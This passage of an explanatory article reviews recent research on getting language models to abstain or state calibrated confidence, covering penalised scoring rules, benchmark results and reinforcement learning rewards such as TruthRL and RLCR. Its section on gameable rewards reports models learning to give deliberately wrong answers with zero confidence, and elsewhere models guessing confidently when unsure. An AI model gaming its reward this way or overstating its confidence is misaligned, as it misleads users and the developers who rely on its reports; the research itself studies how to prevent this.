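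Other researchers have tested larger models, with mixed results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the RiskEval test to ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models rarely abstained, and their abstention rate stayed nearly the same as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the models were usually wrong.

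The prompt may have contributed to this. It listed the points but not the threshold, so the models had to work that out. It also included the phrase "Provide your best answer", which could sound like an instruction to answer rather than abstain. In a second version, Wang's team added that models should abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

The models had also stated their confidence in each answer, so Wang and colleagues could apply the threshold themselves by discarding answers whose confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. The researchers divide each score by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, and on this scale GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it.

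All ten models still scored below zero after this correction, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated 91% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty. If "I don't know" earns γ points, a model should answer when p − (1 − p)L > γ, which rearranges to

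p > (L + γ)/(1 + L).

The table shows how GPT-5 mini responded to 14,267 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The penalty was 1 point throughout, and the thresholds come from the formula.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% |

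A reward of 0.2 points for abstaining reduced the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points, but raising the reward to 0.8 points reduced it by only another 4 percentage points. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

The size of the penalty mattered even less. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, increasing the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini answered about 69% of questions in both cases. Zong and colleagues also tried a reward of 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer. Abstaining always scored higher under that rule, yet the model still answered about 43% of the questions (calculated from other rates in the paper). The model ran at minimum reasoning effort and might have handled the arithmetic better with more.

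Zong's team did find a prompt that improved the model's choices. It combined the points (with a reward of 0.4) with a request for a confidence rating and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 53% when given the question alone. Without the request for a confidence rating, it answered only 25% and withheld many more answers that would have been right.

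The most encouraging results come from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with four options each, to four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. They measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The models mostly abstained where their confidence had been low, and confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as the other factors tested.

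To test whether confidence affects how often Gemma abstains, the researchers changed it inside the model. They recorded Gemma's internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it and abstain if the rating was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow it exactly. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a calibrated model that followed the instruction would have answered every question. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1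 70B, out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when first allowed to abstain.

These studies suggest that a model's confidence affects whether it answers much more than a number in the prompt does. Spelling out the steps may help. Kumaran's team did so and saw abstention rise with the threshold, while Wang's team gave only the points and saw almost no change. But the studies also used different models and questions, and Moon's checkpoints did not respond to a threshold stated explicitly in the prompt.

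Models' poor compliance with stated penalties is not a reason to reject the proposal. Developers have had little reason to train models to adjust their answers to a stated penalty, since few benchmarks include one. An open-rubric benchmark would show which models fail to adjust, and models would score higher once their developers fixed the problem.

### Penalties in human exams

Students already take tests like this. OpenAI's preprint cites India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States as tests that have subtracted points for errors or given partial credit for blanks. The SAT, the American college admissions test, also penalised wrong answers until 2016. The instructions for these exams include the marking rule, and candidates often know how sure they should be before answering.

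A drawback of such marking is that the score depends on a candidate's willingness to take risks as well as on knowledge. Suppose two students know the same amount, and each has a 60% chance of being right on each of 20 questions, with L = 1. One answers them all and can expect 12 right and 8 wrong, for a score of 4. The other is more cautious, leaves them all blank and scores 0.

Moon's checkpoints behaved like the cautious student when they had the "I abstain" line. At t = 0.5 they answered only 7% of questions and were right on 82% of those. For comparison, Moon applied a threshold outside the model. Each model judged in a separate chat whether its own answer was true, and Moon used questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability. Keeping only answers with a probability above 50% raised the share of questions answered to 46%, with 71% accuracy. The average net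 score rose from about 0.05 to 0.18 per question, so the checkpoints had been withholding many answers worth giving.

The outside threshold worked less well on unfamiliar material. When Moon set up the conversion with questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, and applied it to PopQA, the result at t = 0.75 was worse than always abstaining. A developer who controls abstention this way needs sample questions similar to the ones users will ask.

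A benchmark can tell caution from ignorance more easily than an exam can. An exam board tests each candidate once, under one marking rule, but a benchmark can ask a model the same questions under several penalties, because the model doesn't remember its earlier attempts. The model's score at L = 0 shows how much it knows, and its scores at higher penalties show how well it chooses which answers to withhold.

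### Real users and hedged answers

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to be careful when a question states a scoring rule and still guess when it doesn't. This is a serious concern because, in Moon's results, small changes of wording had large effects on abstention.

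Kalai's team suggests that closed-rubric tests could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift, so the second error would carry a larger penalty. But someone would have to choose those penalties, and a main reason for stating the penalty in the question was to avoid disagreement over that choice.

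Stated thresholds could still be useful when a company builds a product on a model. OpenAI's preprint allows the rule to go in the system message, the standing instructions a developer writes for a chatbot. The developer of a tool for pharmacists could set a 90% threshold there, and the pharmacist would never need to mention it. This works only if the model follows the threshold, which most models in these studies did not do reliably.

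Open rubrics also don't solve the problem of grading hedged answers. The preprint acknowledges that a model can signal doubt in other ways, such as hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. It suggests that a model should give the most useful reply it can at the required confidence. A model that isn't 75% sure of the mathematician's date of birth might be 75% sure that the birth was in autumn. SimpleQA's grader would probably mark "sometime in autumn" as not attempted, the same grade as "I don't know", although the answer narrows the date to a few months.

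Even abstentions can be hard to recognise. In Moon's experiment without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies abstained in the first sentence, and the grading language model counted another 7.7% as abstentions because of later text. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of this second kind, which a simple program missed because it searched only the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". Moon checked 60 replies on which the two methods disagreed. The grading model matched the final human-reviewed label on 87% of them, and the program on 10%.

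Requiring a fixed phrase would make abstentions easy to count, but it can also change how often models abstain. Moon's "I abstain" line raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

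## Training models with rewards for abstaining and for calibrated confidence

To test whether rewarding correct answers makes models guess, researchers can train two copies of one model that differ only in the reward. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a question, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, developers often use accuracy as the reward, so accuracy is scored at every step of training instead of once at the end.

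### Abstention before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it admits ignorance, asks for the missing detail or points out a false assumption. Abstention recall is the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

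The table compares models before and after training for reasoning. The two Tülu 3 rows cover only the last stage of that model's training, which used a reward for correct answers.

| Before | After | Accuracy (%) | Abstention recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78 → 81 | 66 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 | 75 → 80 | 71 → 43 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 70B, final | 79 → 79 | 67 → 66 |
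| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 8B, final | 74 → 75 | 53 → 51 |

The first two models lost 24 points of recall on average, but they are weak evidence about the effect of rewards. Both learned to reason by imitating another model's worked solutions, so the large drop may come from copying solutions that nearly always end in an answer. The Tülu rows show the effect of the correctness reward alone, which was a loss of only one or two points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also abstained almost as often as GPT-4o, at 66% against 69%.

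An earlier stage of Tülu's training that used preference data raised abstention recall by ten points in both model sizes. Preference training therefore doesn't always teach models to hide gaps in the information they were given, even though reward models tend to score hedged answers lower.

Kirichenko's team also found that the models' reasoning often mentioned the missing information, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models detect when a problem has no solution, though they fail to abstain. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of unsolvable math problems.

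### A reward with three values

Most questions in AbstentionBench can't be answered by anyone. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used questions that do have answers and changed the reward directly. One version gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the net score.

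Their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of replies to each question. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. With the two-valued reward, both get −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstention and the wrong answer become less likely by the same amount. The two-valued reward can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely. With the three-valued reward, an abstention becomes more likely when the other replies are wrong and less likely when they are right.

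The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on three other question sets (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). These results are percentages of questions, with no documents for the model to consult. The averages for the other three sets and both abstention columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward in training | CRAG: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Other sets: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
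|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 55.9 | 14.6 |
| Two-valued | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 49.7 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a scoring rule can cause guessing. The two trained models had the same starting point, data and method. The model trained with the two-valued reward, which scored abstaining the same as a wrong answer, stopped abstaining altogether, and its error rate rose by about 13 points on CRAG and 9 on the other sets. Per 100 CRAG questions, the model trained with the three-valued reward gave 4.1 fewer correct answers than the two-valued model, but also 40.9 fewer wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, the three-valued model scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a tenth of a point.

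The two-valued reward doesn't always increase errors. When the model could read retrieved documents, that reward raised its accuracy on CRAG from 48.8% to 60.3% and lowered its error rate from 43.5% to 39.5%, presumably because the model got better at using the documents. Under the three-valued reward, the error rate was much lower, at 19.4%, and accuracy was 56.6%.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using either a reward for correct answers alone or one that also penalized errors. On two question sets, the models trained with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons when errors lost points. But they still scored below zero in five of the six, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

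Training a model on examples of "I don't know" works less well than using the three-valued reward. Wei and Yang's team made such examples with a method called R-Tuning. They asked the model each training question 256 times and changed the answer to "I don't know" for the questions it never got right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to the training questions, the original model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, it got 2.4% right and abstained 91.3% of the time. The model trained with the three-valued reward got 84.6% right and made fewer errors than the original.

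### How much to pay for an abstention

Under the three-valued reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 50%. If an abstention earns r instead of 0, this threshold becomes (1 + r)/2, as in Zong and colleagues' prompts. Wei and Yang's team tested three values of r on CRAG, with documents provided. The thresholds, the shares of correct answers and the last column of the table are calculated from their results.

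| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that zero is the best reward for an abstention, but they judged the models by net score, which favours a 50% threshold. At L = 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores highest. A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing this reward, but each level of caution needs a new training run.

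Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed reward treats easy and hard questions alike. Their method computes p̂, the share of attempted answers in each group that are right, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. If one of four attempts is right, abstentions gain 0.5, and if three are, they lose 0.5.

The adjustment is positive below 50% and negative above it, so it only strengthens the three-valued reward's existing incentive, without moving the threshold. The gain was correspondingly modest. In a single training run, Llama 3.1 8B with the adjustment beat its TruthRL counterpart on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets. A weaker version of the adjustment made both abstention and accuracy collapse.

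### A reward for stated confidence

Another approach has the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

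The squared gap between confidence and correctness is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

To see what the whole reward encourages, suppose the answer is correct with probability p. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

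p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is a loss unless q = p, so whatever answer the model gives, it does best by stating its honest chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If it is torn between an answer with a 60% chance and one with a 30% chance, the first is worth 0.36 and the second 0.09. (Artificial Analysis's Decision Score is the same formula on a scale from 0 to 100.)

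Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. For comparison, they trained another copy on correctness alone and asked for its confidence only during testing. They tested both on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including SimpleQA and mathematics. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

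| Reward in training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence term reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also improved AUROC, which Leng and colleagues' changes to preference training had left almost unchanged. On the other sets, training for correctness made calibration worse than in the original model, while RLCR roughly halved the error. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large, equal to that of a model that gives 77% confidence and is right 56% of the time.

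Training on mathematics gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.9% with the correctness reward and 72.7% with RLCR, while RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.25 but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number, but this analysis was not the main cause of the improvement. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

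Unlike the three-valued reward, RLCR does not reduce the number of wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR gave 37.9 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 37.0 for the model trained with the correctness reward. The user benefits only if the chatbot displays its confidence or withholds answers when its confidence is below some threshold.

### Training across many thresholds

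A company may want a cautious assistant for pharmacists and a bolder one for film suggestions without training two models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a single model that lets the user choose a confidence threshold, t. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for any t, it answers when its chance of being right is at least t and abstains otherwise.

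In their most literal attempt to follow the OpenAI preprint, they picked a random threshold t for each training problem, stated it in the prompt in the preprint's words, and applied the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The attempt failed because the model, Qwen3-4B, learned to abstain more, but about equally often at every threshold. It even declined problems at t = 0, where it should always answer, and so solved fewer than a model trained with the ordinary reward. A lack of training on stated penalties therefore doesn't fully explain why models comply with them poorly.

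Wu and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. One source of the trouble may be how GRPO calculates advantages. It divides by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains all three outcomes: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Their second attempt removed the threshold from the prompt. The model states a confidence q with each answer, and a program withholds the answer if q is below t. The researchers averaged the reward over all thresholds. If every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally, the average is 2qc − q². Since c is always 0 or 1, this equals c − (q − c)², the RLCR reward. Training a model with the RLCR reward therefore already trains it for every threshold.

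Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. It then answered SimpleQA questions without further training. The calibration measure is a smoothed version of the usual one.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
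| Correctness reward | 36.1 | 0.56 | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Confidence reward | 39.5 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 43.8 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On mathematics, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems. Some of this ability carried over to SimpleQA, where its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on facts it had never trained on.

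Wu and colleagues describe the small model's calibration on SimpleQA as on par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its calibration error matches Gemini's 0.45 but is worse than Grok's 0.31, and neither is a demanding standard. If the program withholds answers below 50% confidence, the model chooses correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions. It knows only about 6% of the answers, so abstaining on every question would be right about 94% of the time.

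### Rewards that models can game

Both RLCR and Wu's method include a term for correctness. Without it, a useless model can score better than an honest one. With the Brier score alone, the reward is −(q − c)². An honest model that is 60% sure has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while a model that gives a deliberately absurd answer and states 0% confidence loses nothing. The second model is perfectly calibrated, like the always-wrong model that Kalai and colleagues described.

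Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do learn this trick. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards on four sets of mathematics and reading questions. When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets.

A correctness term that is too small relative to the confidence term leaves a subtler loophole, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence can earn more than an honest answer. If the reward is c − 2(q − c)², the wrong answer earns 0, while an honest answer earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared gap, the break-even point is about 65%. The table shows accuracy on Tan and colleagues' version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

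| Reward | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus squared gap (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The proportional losses were largest on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might welcome that reply, and doubling the squared gap in effect sets a 50% threshold for answering. But the effect was hard to control. The same reward barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to zero on another, including on easy problems that the model trained for correctness solved 53% of the time.

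Tan and colleagues proved that the rewards safe from this are exactly those that average the exam-style reward over thresholds, as Wu's team did, with any weight on each threshold and optionally a constant bonus for being correct. By choosing the weights, a developer can decide whether to penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more, and the trained models mostly tended toward overconfidence or underconfidence as intended.

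A reward that is safe from gaming can still train a model poorly. One of the rewards that passed the test cut accuracy on easy problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, from 53% to 33%.

### Collapse into always abstaining

A reward for abstaining can also make a model abstain too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when answering every question would lose points on average. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 3 and a model is right on half of its questions. Answering them all would earn 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point per question, but some would still be worth answering. A question with a 90% chance of success, for example, earns 0.6 points on average.

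An ideal test-taker would answer only the questions where answering raises its expected score. But training doesn't adjust a model's behavior on each question separately. If one shared tendency to answer affects all the questions, the many where answering lowers the expected score weaken that tendency, and the model also stops answering the ones where it would gain points on average.

Once a model almost always abstains, it has trouble recovering. If a is the probability that the model answers, the training signal from the reward is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.01, because the model then produces very few answers that could be rewarded. Developers usually add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should help it recover, but Che and colleagues proved that the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor.

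A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises from −1 towards 0 as the model stops answering, which looks like steady improvement on the training curve. In their test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve in fewer than ten training steps. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering, but it started again much later, as the theory predicts.

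GRPO adds a further distortion when answers are rare, because a group of eight replies then usually contains at most one answer. A lone answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty L. The model therefore trains as if L were 1. A developer who sets L = 4.5 wants the model to answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but the training signal then favours answering above 50%.

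Training risks collapse but doesn't always cause it. The original Llama model in the TruthRL experiment got only about 40% of CRAG questions right without documents, so answering everything would have lost points at L = 1. After training, it still answered 55% of them. Che and colleagues' proof also assumes a separation between the decision to answer and the content of the answer that ordinary language models don't have.

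To address this, they remove abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and is rewarded for both. A program applies the confidence threshold afterwards. Wu's team first stated the thresholds in their prompts, and arrived at the same design when that failed.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer may not need to retrain a chatbot if a program is going to withhold some of its answers anyway. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared retraining with filtering on Qwen3-14B. For retraining, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or reply "IDK" according to a threshold in the prompt. For filtering, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the selector, to judge whether each answer was correct. A simpler filter used the original model's own judgement of its answers, adjusted with 500 questions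 whose answers were known.

They trained on TriviaQA and tested on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, which contains real search queries, at thresholds (t) of 65% and 85%. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t, and an abstention earned 0. The table gives averages per 100 questions, with the counts of right and wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Score | NQ-Open: right | Wrong | Score |
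|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | −14.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 21.5 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Simple filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.8 | −3.1 |
| Selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through 11 more right answers than the simple filter and about as many wrong ones. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer errors than the original model but did worse than the simple filter. Its results varied so much between runs that the researchers could not tell which of its four versions was best. On NQ-Open, no method beat a model that always abstains.

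The threshold in the prompt also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions they answered by about two percentage points. The reduction was just as large in a version trained with a reward that did not depend on the threshold.

The comparison favours the selector somewhat, because it trained on 2,000 questions while each reinforcement learning run used 504. TruthRL used a different model, more elaborate grading and different data, so these results do not contradict its findings. They show that a developer should compare any retrained model with a filter that needs little compute before crediting the training. Damani and colleagues reached a similar result with a separate classifier, which nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA and had a higher AUROC on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67), though it did worse on unfamiliar subjects.

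### Larger models and longer answers

Apart from Tülu 3, the models in these training experiments had at most 14 billion parameters. Large companies are at least studying such rewards, since researchers at Meta and ByteDance wrote the TruthRL and behavioural calibration papers. But in both papers they trained small open models.

The evidence on whether frontier models are trained with these rewards is indirect. When Wu's team asked leading models for their confidence on BeyondAIME, GPT-5 and o4-mini gave higher confidence on problems they were more likely to solve, while most other companies' models gave similar confidence whether or not they were likely to solve the problem. OpenAI may have rewarded calibration, or the calibration may be a by-product of other training. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is equally ambiguous, since a company could achieve it with a three-valued reward,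 examples of abstention or a hidden filter.

Model size could change the results in either direction. A larger model gets more questions right, so answering everything is less likely to lose points and set off a collapse. But its remaining errors may be plausible ones that it makes confidently, which a penalty does little to prevent.

Developers also train deployed chatbots on several rewards at once. A reward model that gives "I'm not sure" a lower score would counteract a reward for admitting doubt, and none of these experiments combined the two. Most of the experiments had models state confidence as a number, which doesn't show whether a model that has learned to report 0.6 would also write "probably" in an ordinary conversation.

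All of these rewards depend on telling right answers from wrong ones, so grading mistakes become part of the training. Terven's team graded replies by exact match with a list of accepted answers. When they reviewed 150 replies, chosen to cover different kinds of cases, they found 40 correct ones that the grading program had marked wrong. A model trained on such grades can learn to withhold correct answers.

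Longer replies are harder still, because a single grade covers many claims. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful steps instead of hiding the whole reply. They had grades only for the final answers, so they combined the steps' confidences into one number. Multiplying them hid overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall confidence of 11%, which looks suitably low for a wrong solution even though no single step is flagged as doubtful.

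Using the lowest confidence in the solution, instead of multiplying the confidences, gives the model a reason to flag the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging each step, this raised AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 in the original model to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication. The method suits mathematics because one bad step usually makes the result wrong. A biography of a little-known mathematician, by contrast, has no final answer to grade, and a wrong birthday doesn't make its other sentences false.
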